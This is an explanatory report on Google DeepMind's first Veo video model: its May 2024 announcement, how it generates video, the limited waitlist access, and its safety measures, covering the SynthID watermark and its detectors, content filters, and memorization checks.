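# Google DeepMind's First Veo Video Model: The May 2024 Announcement and Its Safety Measures

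## What did Google announce and release on 14 May 2024?

Veo is a video generation model from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It turns a text description, a still image or an existing video into a new video clip. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, announced the first version on 14 May 2024 in the keynote of I/O, Google's annual developer conference. Only later versions have numbers in their names (Veo 2, Veo 3).

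The announcement drew attention mostly because of comparisons with Sora, the video generator whose sample clips OpenAI had published in February 2024. The comparison appeared in headlines such as PetaPixel's *Google’s Veo Video Generator and Imagen 3 Try to Keep Up* (2024), and VentureBeat wrote that nothing had come close to Sora's realism until Veo. In May 2024, most people could not use either of these two best-known video generators. The Hindu noted that OpenAI had given Sora to a limited team of testers. ETCentric's *Veo AI Image Generator and Imagen 3 Unveiled at Google I/O*, citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI was pitching Sora to Hollywood and planned a public release later in the year. Sora was released in December, Fortune (2024) reported.

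### The four launch texts

Google spread the announcement over four texts, which differ in what they cover and sometimes in what they promise.

Google's I/O blog post, *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, is the broadest. In it, Google executives Eli Collins and Douglas Eck presented Veo together with a new image model, Imagen 3, and some music tools. They made the general claims about quality, named the earlier research behind Veo and set out a plan for YouTube. In a separate post, *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX*, Google product managers Iljic and Yim (2024) gave the terms of access to VideoFX, the experimental tool through which selected people could use Veo. Google DeepMind covered the watermark in another post, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024).

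The fourth text was the product page on Google DeepMind's website, titled "Veo: our most capable generative video model". People often attach that title to the I/O blog post, whose heading reads "our most capable video generation model". The confusion is understandable because DeepMind also used the product page's wording in a post on X that day, which iPhone in Canada's *Google Veo Creates AI Video For You That’s Pretty Surreal* (2024) reproduced. In both versions, "our" limits the claim to Google's own models.

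In its press list for the day, Google (2024) linked the three blog posts as separate announcements but left out the product page. That page had most of the technical detail, including the editing features and the checks for copied training material, neither of which the I/O post mentioned.

### How Veo generated a video

On the product page Google credited Veo's results to "latent diffusion transformers". Each of the three words names a separate idea.

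Diffusion is a way of generating something by removing noise. During training, engineers take real videos, mix random noise into them in varying amounts, and train a neural network to estimate the noise. In the textbook form, a clean example z₀ becomes a noisy one by

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

where ε is random noise and the two coefficients set how much of the original survives at noise level t. The network sees z_t, the noise level and a description of the video, and training pushes its estimate of ε towards the true value. Once it can do this well, it can also start from noise alone. It estimates the noise, removes a little, and repeats, until it arrives at a video that nobody filmed. Google published no equations for Veo at launch, so its exact recipe may have differed.

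"Latent" means that the denoising happens on a compressed version of the video. One 1080p frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about two million, so a minute of film at 24 frames a second has about three billion. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes about nine billion numbers, and running a large network over all of them many times would be very slow. Google said that Veo used compressed representations, called latents, and that these cut the time needed to generate a video. In *Veo*, its technical report on Veo 3, a later version, Google explained that autoencoders do the compressing. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together, one to shrink the data and the other to rebuild it.

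A transformer is the type of network that does the denoising. It can relate any part of its input to any other part, so a patch of one frame can influence a patch of a frame several seconds later. Video needs this more than still images do. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google’s Veo*, paraphrasing the product page, explains that characters, objects or whole scenes can flicker, jump or morph between frames. Google claimed that its transformers "reduce the appearance of these inconsistencies", not that they prevent them.

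Google also published a diagram of the whole process. Vina, in *Generating videos with Google DeepMind’s Veo*, and Weights & Biases' *Deepmind Unveils Veo Video Generator Model* both walked through it, and their accounts agree on the order:

1. The user writes a text prompt and may add an image.
2. A text encoder called UL2 converts the words into numbers that the rest of the system can use. A separate encoder does the same for the image.
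3. The system merges the two results into one "embedded prompt".
4. The diffusion model receives the embedded prompt and a noisy compressed video. It removes the noise in steps, with the prompt steering the result, and ends with a clean compressed video.
5. A decoder expands the compressed video into 1080p frames.

The diagram does not show where an existing video would enter, although Google said Veo could edit one. In general, a diffusion model can edit a clip by compressing it, adding noise only to the part that should change, and generating that part again. Google did not say whether Veo worked this way.

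VentureBeat, citing the product page, reported that Google had added more detail to the captions of Veo's training videos. A model learns what words mean from these captions, so more detailed captions should help it follow more detailed instructions. In the I/O post, Google listed seven earlier models that Veo built on, from Generative Query Network to Lumiere, but didn't explain what Veo took from each.

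### What Google claimed, and what the clips looked like

Google's main claim was that Veo could generate 1080p clips longer than a minute. A user could reach that length with one prompt or with a series of prompts that together told a story, according to Vina. Runway, perhaps the most popular video generator at the time, could still export only at 720p in December 2024, according to Fortune.

Google also said Veo would give users unusual control over their videos. It would respond to film terms such as "timelapse" or "aerial shots of a landscape". It could make a video from a text prompt and a still image, following the image's style. It could also edit an existing video as instructed, and Google's example was adding kayaks to an aerial shot of a coastline. With masked editing, users could mark an area of the picture and describe a change, and Veo would change only that area.

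Outsiders could judge these claims only from clips that Google had picked and said it had not modified, and their assessments differed. VentureBeat found the results nearly indistinguishable from live action or skilled computer animation. 9to5Google's *You can try Google Veo* was less favorable, reporting that backgrounds would suddenly shift and that highly detailed areas lacked cohesion. TechCrunch described objects that vanished and came back, and cars that reversed in ways no real car could. The Hindu's reporter noticed that few clips showed human faces and bodies clearly, and that some felt over-edited.

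The critical reports deserve more weight here because a company tends to choose good samples of its own work, so any fault that still appears in them is probably common. Google also said its design reduced faults of this kind. An object that disappears and returns is a failure of consistency between frames, and a car that reverses impossibly is a failure of physics, which Google said it had improved.

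Similar problems were still visible seven months later, when Google offered Veo to some business customers. Kowatek's *Google’s generative AI video model is available in private preview* (2024), a repost of an Engadget article, described one sample in which marshmallows heated by a campfire did not brown and another in which hands in a concert crowd were distorted.

Hassabis also gave no measurements for Veo. Earlier in the keynote, the colleague who presented Imagen 3 said independent evaluators had preferred it to other popular image models in side-by-side comparisons, but Coconote's transcript has no such comparison for Veo. A film about Donald Glover followed Hassabis's remarks.

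Glover, the actor, musician and creator of the television series *Atlanta*, had worked with Google through his creative studio, Gilga. The keynote film showed him and Google staff meeting at Gilga's farm to make a short film with Veo. His main point was that the tool let him make mistakes faster, which he called all an artist really wants. Matthieu Kim Lorrain, another speaker in the film, said that a director on a normal shoot cannot try as many versions as he would like. Vina said Veo could be used to test moving camera shots before filming them, so that fewer takes are needed on the day.

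Visualizing ideas for a film is a believable use for a video generator, even a faulty one, because a rough preview doesn't need correct physics. But the film is weak evidence about Veo. Google's own people helped with the work, and Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind gave no data to support his claim that they could visualize ideas 10 or 100 times faster. The I/O post also presented the footage as a preview of a film project, not a finished work.

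### Who could use it

Very few people could use Veo when Google announced it. Iljic and Yim wrote that VideoFX was in private preview, starting in the United States, and that others could join a waitlist. In its I/O post, Google described those with access as "select creators". 9to5Google reported that applicants filled in a form for "trusted testers" and that Google would review the entries on a rolling basis. Google did not announce how many people it would admit. It promised to bring some of Veo's capabilities to YouTube Shorts and other products "in the future", but gave no date.

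On the same day, Google made two creative tools it had already launched, ImageFX for images and MusicFX for music, available in 110 countries and 37 languages. Its new video and image models, Veo and Imagen 3, went to selected users first, and both had waitlists. The Imagen 3 waitlist was in ImageFX.

Google gave two accounts of when access to Veo would begin. In its I/O post, it said that Veo was available to select creators "starting today". On stage, Hassabis said that some of the features would reach select creators "over the coming weeks" and that the waitlist was open. iPhone in Canada, closely following the product page, also reported "over the coming weeks".

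The two versions are compatible if the waitlist opened on 14 May and Google let people in gradually afterwards. A recap published the next day, *100 things we announced at I/O 2024*, is weak evidence for this. In it, McHugh-Johnson (2024) wrote that Google had rolled out Imagen 3 to trusted testers, but only that it had announced Veo and VideoFX. The sign-up form certainly opened on 14 May, but it is unclear whether any outsider beyond partners such as Glover generated a video that day.

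VideoFX also seems to have offered less than Google said Veo could do. Iljic and Yim said the tool made clips from "just a text prompt" and did not mention image input, video input or masked editing. They said it had a Storyboard mode, in which a user could work scene by scene and add music. Hassabis was more cautious about this too, saying in the keynote that Google was still "exploring" storyboarding and longer scenes. The claim of clips longer than a minute was therefore about Veo itself, and people admitted to VideoFX from the waitlist could not count on getting clips that long.

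### The announced safeguards

Google said that SynthID, its watermarking system, would put an imperceptible signal into every frame of every video that Veo generated on VideoFX. On the product page, it added that videos passed through safety filters, which block prohibited content, and memorization checks, which look for copies of training material. It said these measures would help reduce privacy, copyright and bias risks. In the I/O post, Google also mentioned safety tests, "guardrails" and consultation with creators and other outside parties.

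## What could the SynthID watermark show, and what could it not?

If the detector finds a SynthID watermark, an AI tool that uses SynthID probably made or edited the video. A negative result is not good evidence that a video was made without AI, because the video could have come from another company's model, or from Veo with the watermark damaged. In May 2024, the public had no way to check a video for the watermark.

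### How SynthID marks a video

Google DeepMind based SynthID's video watermark on its earlier one for images, which makes small changes to the pixels. A separate program can then scan the frames for the signal. Because the signal is part of the picture, it remains when someone renames the file or strips out its metadata. Every frame carries the signal, so a short clip should too.

Google disclosed little more about the video mark at launch. It said the mark did not affect a video's quality or the speed of making it. On an early product page, *SynthID*, Google DeepMind said it had designed the mark to survive cropping, filters, color changes, frame rate changes and lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. But it gave no figures for how often the detector missed the mark in an edited clip or flagged a clip that had no mark.

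Google was more open about its text watermark, which it introduced in the same announcement, than about its video watermark. It acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation could greatly weaken the text watermark, and it promised a detailed research paper. It listed no such weaknesses for the video watermark and didn't promise a paper on it.

### What Google measured in 2025

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), published 17 months later, described the design of the image watermarking system and tested a version of it. Sven Gowal was also one of the two leaders of the video watermarking project.

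The system has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder adds the mark to a finished image, changing it very little. The decoder takes any image and returns a score indicating whether the mark is present. The encoder needs no information about the model that made the image, so Google can use the same system for all its image generators, including future ones.

Engineers train the two networks together. In the paper's notation, they look for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimize

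E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, τ is a random everyday alteration such as a crop, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalizes the decoder for missing a mark, and the second for detecting one that isn't there. The final condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked image below a limit ε. A higher limit would allow a stronger mark, but people might see it.

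After training, the engineers choose a cut-off score above which the decoder reports a watermark. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same cut-off.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration. They set the cut-off so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average, even after severe alterations. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the alterations varied at random. When every alteration was at its most severe, it found 99.72%, while the best competing system found 83.37% of its own marks. SynthID-O did worst on severe combinations of alterations, where the decoder found 98.06%. In a separate study, people looking for visual faults found that SynthID-O added fewer than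 any competitor.

These are strong results, but they come from the developer. Google's team chose the alterations and had trained its system to withstand alterations of this kind, which may partly explain its lead over competitors.

The design very probably carries over to video. Gowal and colleagues say that SynthID-Image had marked more than ten billion items, including video frames, and that their conclusions about deployment and threats apply to other media.

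The detection rates can't be applied to Veo's videos because they describe still images and a variant for partners, which may differ from the one Google used for Veo. Video compression also differs from image compression, since it usually stores many frames only as changes from neighboring frames.

A video detector must also combine the results from many frames into one answer. Suppose it wrongly flagged 0.1% of single frames and reported a watermark whenever it flagged any frame. A one-minute clip at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, so if the errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag about 76% of unmarked clips. Neighboring frames look alike, so the true figure would be lower, but the rule would still be bad. A better detector would pool the evidence from many frames, which could make it more reliable for video than for single images. The paper's measurements do not show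 how well Google's detector does this.

### Deliberate attacks

All these figures concern ordinary editing, not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Google DeepMind wrote in its May 2024 post that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI content. It also wrote that the technique was not built to directly stop "motivated adversaries" such as hackers, although it could make misuse harder. The second remark comes from the part of the post about text, but Google claimed no greater protection for video.

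Engadget's *Google expands digital watermarks to AI-made video and text* (2024) raised the same doubt. It noted that researchers had shown watermarks can be easy to evade, and questioned whether they offer enough protection on their own. Gowal and colleagues later called perfect security impossible and said they aimed to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

They also worried about forgery, in which someone adds a false mark to unmarked content. A forged mark could make real footage look AI-generated, and a trusted detector would make the lie more convincing.

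Google can only partly repair such weaknesses later. It can update the decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks in videos that people have already downloaded, so any flaws from the May 2024 encoder remain in those clips. The mark is most useful when nobody is trying to defeat it, for example when someone reposts a Veo clip without knowing where it came from.

### Who could run a check

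A video watermark helps only if someone can detect it. In May 2024 Google started watermarking Veo's videos but announced no public detector for them. Google DeepMind's SynthID page named one public tool, the "About this image" feature in Search and Chrome, but it handled only images, so a journalist with a suspicious clip would have had to ask Google to check it.

The first dedicated detection tool came a year later. On 20 May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a website where users could upload a file and see which parts of it probably carried the watermark. Only early testers could use it at first, while journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist. The site could not check videos at launch, but a footnote said that video detection would follow "in the coming weeks".

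The public could first check videos for SynthID through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Google introduced image checks there on 20 November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Video checks followed in December, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). That was 19 months after Google began watermarking Veo's output.

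Google limited each video checked in Gemini to 100 MB and 90 seconds. Gemini scanned the sound and the picture separately and reported which segments contained the watermark. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists a quota of about ten video checks in any 24 hours, totaling up to five minutes. This is enough for someone with one doubtful clip, but a newsroom covering an election would soon reach the limit.

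In May 2026, Google brought SynthID checks to Search and Chrome, and Quartz (2026) reported that they would cover video as well as images and audio. Google had decided against a public website for the checks at that point, according to ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search*. But on 7 October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a detector website for everyone.

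The website recognizes marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Simons (2026) complained in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Rijo reported that the terms also forbid bulk checks by software.

A reasonable argument for opening a detector slowly is that an attacker who can query it freely can learn from its results. Gowal and colleagues list limits on queries among the possible defenses. Google did not give this reason in its May 2024 post. For those 19 months, most people could not use the mark to learn anything about a Veo video they came across.

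### What a result means

A positive result does not show how much of a video is artificial. In the website's sample result, Google's AI "made or edited" the file, and Constantin (2026) points out in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that this wording does not show which. A filmmaker who changed one object in a real shot could get the same result as someone who generated the whole scene.

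Negative results are easier to misread, and Google's guidance on them is inconsistent. Google says on its help page that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the video. That claim is too strong, because Google says on the same page that Gemini may miss the watermark after many alterations. The page also lists unclear cases, such as very simple pictures and very small edits.

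The website's guidance is more careful. Rijo reports that it tells users a negative result does not entirely rule out AI, since the video may come from a model without SynthID or heavy editing may have degraded the signal. It also warns that the detector can, very rarely, flag a file that never had a watermark. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the website's documents.

An invented example shows how much detecting a watermark and detecting none differ in value as evidence. Suppose someone checks 1,000 clips, of which 100 are AI-made. Only 20 of those 100 carry the SynthID mark, because the others come from models that don't use it. The detector finds 19 of the 20 marked clips and wrongly flags 1 of the other 980, a clip of real footage.

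| Invented example | Detector reports a mark | Detector reports no mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made, with the mark | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| AI-made, without the mark | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Real footage | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector reports a mark in 20 clips, and 19 of those reports (95%) are correct. A negative result lowers the chance that a clip is AI-made from 10% to about 8.3% (81 in 980), so the person checking learns very little from it.

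A better detector would hardly help. Even if it found all 20 marked clips, a clip that tested negative would still have about an 8.2% chance of being AI-made, because the detector would miss the 80 unmarked ones. Wider use of the watermark would help much more. If 80 of the 100 AI-made clips carried it and the detector still found 95% of the marked clips, that chance would fall to about 2.6%. This is the main reason adoption by OpenAI and others matters. In May 2024, the promise to watermark video covered only what Veo made on VideoFX.

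The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common the mark is. If only 1 of the 1,000 clips carried it, and the detector found that clip but also wrongly flagged another, only half of its positive results would be right. Few people could make Veo clips in 2024, so marked ones must have been very rare among online videos. A public detector would have needed an extremely low false alarm rate for its positive results to be trustworthy on videos picked at random.

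### Visible labels and C2PA metadata

Even a perfect detector can't help people who don't use it. In the December Fortune article *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora*, Meyer (2024) argued that SynthID should make political disinformation harder if people check videos for signs of AI. Meyer thought victims of more ordinary fraud would be less likely to look for an invisible mark. Someone who gets a video that seems to show a relative asking for money is more likely to react than to upload it to a detector.

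OpenAI's Sora instead put a visible animation in the bottom right corner of its videos. Viewers can see a label like this as they watch, without any tool. It therefore protects unsuspecting viewers better than an invisible watermark does, as long as it has not been removed.

A visible label in one corner disappears when someone trims that corner, but Google says its invisible mark cannot be cut off this way, according to heise online's *SynthID*. An invisible mark also does not spoil the picture, which mattered because Google was offering Veo to filmmakers, who would hardly want a logo in every shot. And a company can apply an invisible mark to everything its model makes without giving customers a reason to ask for an exception.

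Sora's videos also carried C2PA metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group with a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record, which Google calls Content Credentials, can include the name of the company that signed it, a list of edits and whether AI was involved. That is much more information than a watermark check provides, which is only whether the mark was found. The record can also document that a video came from a camera, which the absence of a SynthID mark cannot do.

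Metadata is vulnerable because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it, and Gowal and colleagues note that it often gets lost by accident. Like a SynthID watermark, it also needs software to read it.

The two methods therefore work better together, and companies have increasingly combined them. Google joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, as it described in *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*. In May 2026, OpenAI added SynthID to its images alongside C2PA metadata.

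Neither method fully answers Meyer's objection, since both depend on someone checking. The best answer is for platforms to check. A video site could scan every upload for SynthID and put a visible label beside the player, so viewers would see the warning without looking for it and nothing would cover the picture. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run on this scale eventually, and Engadget reported in May 2024 that TikTok and Meta were planning to support similar tools. However, the label would not reach someone who received the clip in a private message, and Google DeepMind announced no such scanning for Veo's videos at launch.

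## What did the safety filters and memorization checks do?

Besides the watermark, Google listed safety filters and "memorization checking processes" on the product page and said they help reduce privacy, copyright and bias risks. Google published no method, threshold or test result for either, so outsiders cannot tell how well they worked on the first Veo.

Google's I/O post did not mention memorization, but Google has kept using the product page's sentence about it ever since. Silicon Republic's *Google DeepMind reveals new AI model to rival OpenAI's Sora* (2024) quoted the sentence when covering Veo 2, and a Spanish version appears among the limitations in Google's developer guide, *Genera videos con Veo 3.1 en la API de Gemini*. Google did not explain the checks in either place.

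It is also unclear from the sentence which measure addresses which risk. Memorization checks could help with copyright, and with privacy if the training videos show private people. Bias is harder to match to a measure. A filter judges one video at a time, so it can stop a derogatory clip. But if a model shows a man in nine out of ten videos of doctors, each of those nine is harmless by itself, and someone has to look at many videos together to find the skew.

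### How the filters work

Google has described the filters of later Veo versions in more detail. According to Google Cloud, its business computing service, the filters first check the text, image or video that the user submits, and the user gets an error message if it breaks a rule. The filters then check the finished videos. A user who asks for two videos and receives one can infer that the filters withheld the other.

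A harmless prompt can lead to a harmful video, so checking the prompt is not enough. Google's technical report on Veo 2 gives the example of "a video of a civil conflict", which a model could turn into extreme gore. Sometimes the prompt and the video are each harmless alone but offensive together, as when a model generates a video of a person from a marginalized group for the prompt "image of a pig". Google therefore tested Veo 2 during development with a classifier that assessed the text and the video together.

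Google Cloud's safety filter categories include violent, hateful, sexual, dangerous and vulgar content. The filters also reject photorealistic videos of prominent people, and videos of children unless the customer has permission to generate them. Another category is "third-party content", which Google Cloud describes only as guardrails related to such content. It may cover copyrighted material, but Google Cloud doesn't mention memorization in any category.

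Filters also block harmless videos. In *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, a developer reported that an unremarkable prompt had failed three times in a row. Each time, the job finished but returned a message about an audio problem instead of a video. In *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, on the same Google forum, a user called matstops asked why Veo had refused a request. One complaint in that thread was that the filter mistook private people for public figures.

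An error rate can't be calculated from such anecdotes, but they illustrate the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Google noted in the Veo 2 report that a model refusing every request would break no content rule but would be useless. Filmmakers have more reason than most users to care about refusals, since many ordinary films contain violence.

### Why video models copy their training data

Copying is a natural result of how diffusion models learn. Training rewards the network for recovering the training videos from noise, and gives it no direct reward for inventing new ones. Let x₁, …, x_N be the compressed training clips. Given a noisy clip z_t, the best possible estimate of the clean clip behind it is

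ẑ₀ = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖z_t − α_t xᵢ‖² / 2σ_t² )

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. This is an average of the training clips, in which the clips closest to the noisy one count most. When there is a lot of noise, many clips contribute and the estimate is a blur. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight moves to a single clip. A network that had learned this formula perfectly would therefore end up at a copy of a training clip every time. Real networks can make new videos because they only approximate the formula, relying on general patterns that many clips share.

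Duplicates make copying more likely. A clip that appears 100 times in the training data gets 100 times the weight in the average, and the network also trains on it 100 times as often. Very specific captions can make copying more likely too. With a caption, the average covers only the clips that fit it, and there may be just one. A user who types something close to that caption may then get the clip back.

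Google's detailed captions for Veo's training videos may therefore have had a drawback, because a more detailed caption fits fewer clips. For Veo 2, Google wrote captions at several levels of detail and generated extra ones for variety, which may have weakened the link between each clip and any single caption.

### How a check can find copies

A direct check compares each new video with the training videos. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, used a score that could serve this purpose. A neural network first turns every frame into a list of numbers called an embedding. It does this in such a way that a frame and a copy of it get similar embeddings, even if someone has cropped the copy. The score is then

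score = max over i, j of cos( e(Gᵢ), e(Tⱼ) )

where Gᵢ is a frame of the generated video, Tⱼ is a frame of a training video, e gives the embedding and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. Because the score is the highest one for any pair of frames, a single copied frame is enough to raise it. The system blocks the video if the score is above a chosen threshold. As with the watermark detector's cut-off, fewer misses mean more false alarms, which here would be videos that merely resemble something, such as a new shot of a famous building.

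Chen and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 generated videos that people had labeled as copies or not. A randomly chosen copy scored higher than a randomly chosen non-copy 99.5% of the time.

With a small collection of reference images, a check like this can take little computation. In *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026) compared videos with 250 images of 50 copyrighted characters and other concepts. With a threshold of 0.77, their system flagged 138 of 139 copies and none of 112 other videos. The test was easy, though, and the copies and the other videos came from different generators, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The copies were also based on images the researchers had supplied to the generator, not on memorized training data. Veo could take images too, and a check against its training data would miss a copyrighted image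 that a user supplied if the image wasn't in that data.

A large model would require many more comparisons. If the training set had ten million clips and the developer stored 100 frames of each, checking all 1,440 frames of a one-minute video against every stored frame would take 1.44 trillion comparisons. A good search index would avoid most of them, and Google has relevant experience from YouTube's Content ID system, which already compares uploads with files from rights holders.

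Chen and colleagues consider a search through a whole training set impractical for models trained on vast amounts of data. They propose watching the model at work instead. At each step of denoising, their method compares the model's estimate of the noise with the prompt and its estimate without the prompt:

m_t = ‖ε(z_t, prompt) − ε(z_t, no prompt)‖

For most prompts the difference is fairly small, but it is large when a prompt is tied to a memorized clip, because the prompt pulls the model strongly towards that clip. After one step, which took 0.7 seconds, this signal ranked a copy above another video 89% of the time. Over all 50 steps, which took 35 seconds, the figure was 98%. A developer could therefore stop a suspicious video early and ask the user for a different prompt. But the signal does not identify the copied clip, so someone has to search for the clip to confirm the result.

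Google's phrase "memorization checking processes" could describe either method, or something much cruder, such as a comparison with a small collection of famous films.

### How often video models copied in tests

In March 2024, two months before Google announced Veo, *Frame by Familiar Frame* examined how video diffusion models replicate the content and motion of their training videos. Chen and colleagues objected that the paper relied on sample videos from the models' websites and so could not show how often copying happened.

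Chen and colleagues tried to measure this in October 2024. They looked for duplicates in WebVid-10M, a public collection of captioned videos that many developers had used for training, then prompted four openly available models with 500 captions from the most duplicated clips. They counted a video as copying content if its score was above 0.4. For motion, they compared how the pixels moved over three consecutive pairs of frames, ignoring still shots and simple camera pans, and used a threshold of 0.5.

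| Model | Videos that copied content | Videos that copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, since the researchers chose the prompts most likely to cause copying. They also can't be applied to Veo, because even among these four models, all trained on WebVid-10M, the rate of copied content varied about fivefold.

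The study shows that copying was a real risk for this kind of model, and that adding more data does not reliably remove it. LaVie had also trained on 25 million clips from a private collection, yet it still had the highest rate of copied content. In every model, copied motion was more common than copied content, so a check that only compares frames would miss many cases. Copied motion could matter for privacy, because people can sometimes be recognized by their walk.

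Outsiders could not run the same test on Veo because they needed its training videos, or at least a list of them, and Google published neither.

### What Douglas Eck told TechCrunch

TechCrunch asked Eck, one of the two Google executives behind the I/O post, what the company had done about regurgitation, which is when a model copies its training data. Eck named SynthID and filters for violent and explicit content. Neither prevents copying, because a filter for violence would pass an exact copy of a cooking video, and SynthID would mark that copy as AI-made.

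Perhaps the check existed, as the product page said at the time, and Eck left it out of the interview. It may also have been too minor to come to mind, even though the question was about exactly this problem. Google's later technical documents fit the second explanation better. Its reports and model cards for Veo 2 and Veo 3 describe data processing, filters, a watermark and safety tests, but no memorization check on finished videos.

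Some kind of check probably existed, because Google has kept the claim in its documentation for a product that businesses pay for and would be taking a legal risk if the claim were simply false. But there is no public evidence that the check was strong.

Eck also said only that Google's models "may be" trained on "some" YouTube content, in line with the company's agreements with creators. Fortune read statements like this as a hint that the first Veo's training data included YouTube videos. Google was more open about later versions. Dataconomy quoted Hassabis as saying that Veo 2 had learned physics by watching "a lot of YouTube videos". Boyle's *Google Trains AI on YouTube Videos* reports that a YouTube spokesperson later confirmed to CNBC that the company trains AI models on a subset of the site's videos.

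If the first Veo did learn from YouTube, duplicates would have been a serious concern, because people upload popular clips there repeatedly. TechCrunch reported that Google offered no way for creators to remove work it had already collected. According to Analytics Insight's *Is Google Using YouTube's Video Library for AI Training?*, creators can stop companies such as Apple and Nvidia from training on their videos, but not Google. A filmmaker who worried that Veo might reproduce a scene therefore had to rely on Google's unexplained memorization check.

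Soon after the announcement, Gradient Flow's *AI at Google I/O 2024* criticized the lack of transparency about Veo's training data and methods. An analyst told TechTarget that business customers want to be sure generated material will not lead to intellectual property claims. Google planned to indemnify customers against certain legal claims over Veo's output, but only once Veo was generally available on its business platform. This promise gives Google a financial reason to prevent copying, but it does not show that Google had succeeded in May 2024.

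### What Google tested later

Google first published safety tests for a Veo model with Veo 2, which it announced in December 2024. The *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) is dated 11 April, almost eleven months after Google announced the first Veo. A longer technical report accompanies it.

In that report, Google said it had removed duplicates from the training data "semantically", meaning it removed clips that show much the same thing even if the files differ. It said this was to reduce the risk that outputs "overfit" particular training examples, or follow them too closely. This is a sensible measure against memorization because it deals with a main cause, though not every cause, as Chen and colleagues point out. Google did not report how often Veo 2 still copied training examples, or whether it had treated the first Veo's training data in the same way.

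A team separate from the developers tested Veo 2's filters with prompts designed to produce harmful videos. Google reported "low violation rates across all categories", including child abuse, hate speech, misinformation and violence, but gave no figures, so it is unclear how often the filters failed. Independent groups also tested the model before its general release. Google paid them, but they chose their own methods and wrote their own reports, which Google did not include in its account.

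To look for bias, Google generated 16 videos with Veo 2 for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all, and sorted the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. That is enough to find a general skew, but too few to judge any single profession. If a model were equally likely to show a lawyer as a woman or a man, a batch of 16 videos could by chance have 12 women or only 4. Google published no results from this test for Veo 2. It repeated the test on Veo 3, and the *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model "appears to skew towards lighter skin tones" when the prompt does not specify race. Google did not say how large the skew was, but the finding confirms that bias can remain in a model even when all its videos pass through safety filters.

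Google also found that Veo 2 could make "quite good deepfakes" from a supplied image, although dedicated tools made better ones and gave more control, especially over speech. The model card repeats that dedicated tools were better but leaves out "quite good". This risk was probably smaller in VideoFX in May 2024, because Iljic and Yim described a tool that worked from text alone. The first Veo also seems to have been less useful for the many harmful uses that require readable text in videos. Google reported that Veo 2 was still poor at producing such text, though much better than earlier Veo models.

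Google disclosed less about some of its tests for Veo 3. In the technical report, it no longer claimed low violation rates. It said that testing had found violations of its content policy and that it had fixed "specific issues" before launch. It also said there were four forms of evaluation but listed only three, leaving out evaluation by the independent groups. Neither report gives figures, so this does not show that Veo 3 was less safe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a newer video model, gives no violation rates either.

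Google appears never to have published a model card for the first Veo. An older list of its cards includes Veo 2 as the text-to-video model, but no earlier version. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, updated in July 2026, includes Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 Lite, but it is weaker evidence because it also omits Veo 2. Imagen 3, which Google announced on the same day as Veo, has a card on the older list. Google wrote in the Veo 2 report that it prepares internal model cards before releasing a model, so it may have an unpublished one for the first Veo.

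## Was the waitlist a safety measure, and did it work?

The waitlist reduced the risk from Veo while it lasted by limiting how many people could misuse the model. Safety may not have been Google's main reason for it, though. Google mentioned safety, but a waitlist also let it respond quickly to OpenAI with a model that still had visible faults. Google never published what it learned from the people it admitted, so outsiders can't tell whether the preview made later releases safer.

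### Google's reasons

Eck said that Veo would go to a small set of stakeholders first, so that Google could understand the model's implications before releasing it more widely. This is the usual argument for staged release. A small group can do only limited harm, and while it uses the model, the developer can find and fix problems before giving more people access.

In the I/O post, Google wrote more about usefulness than harm. It was inviting filmmakers to experiment with Veo so it could learn how the model might best support their work, and it said these collaborations gave creators a voice in how it developed its tools. It also said feedback from creators and "other external stakeholders" would help it release the technology safely, but it did not name those stakeholders or report their feedback.

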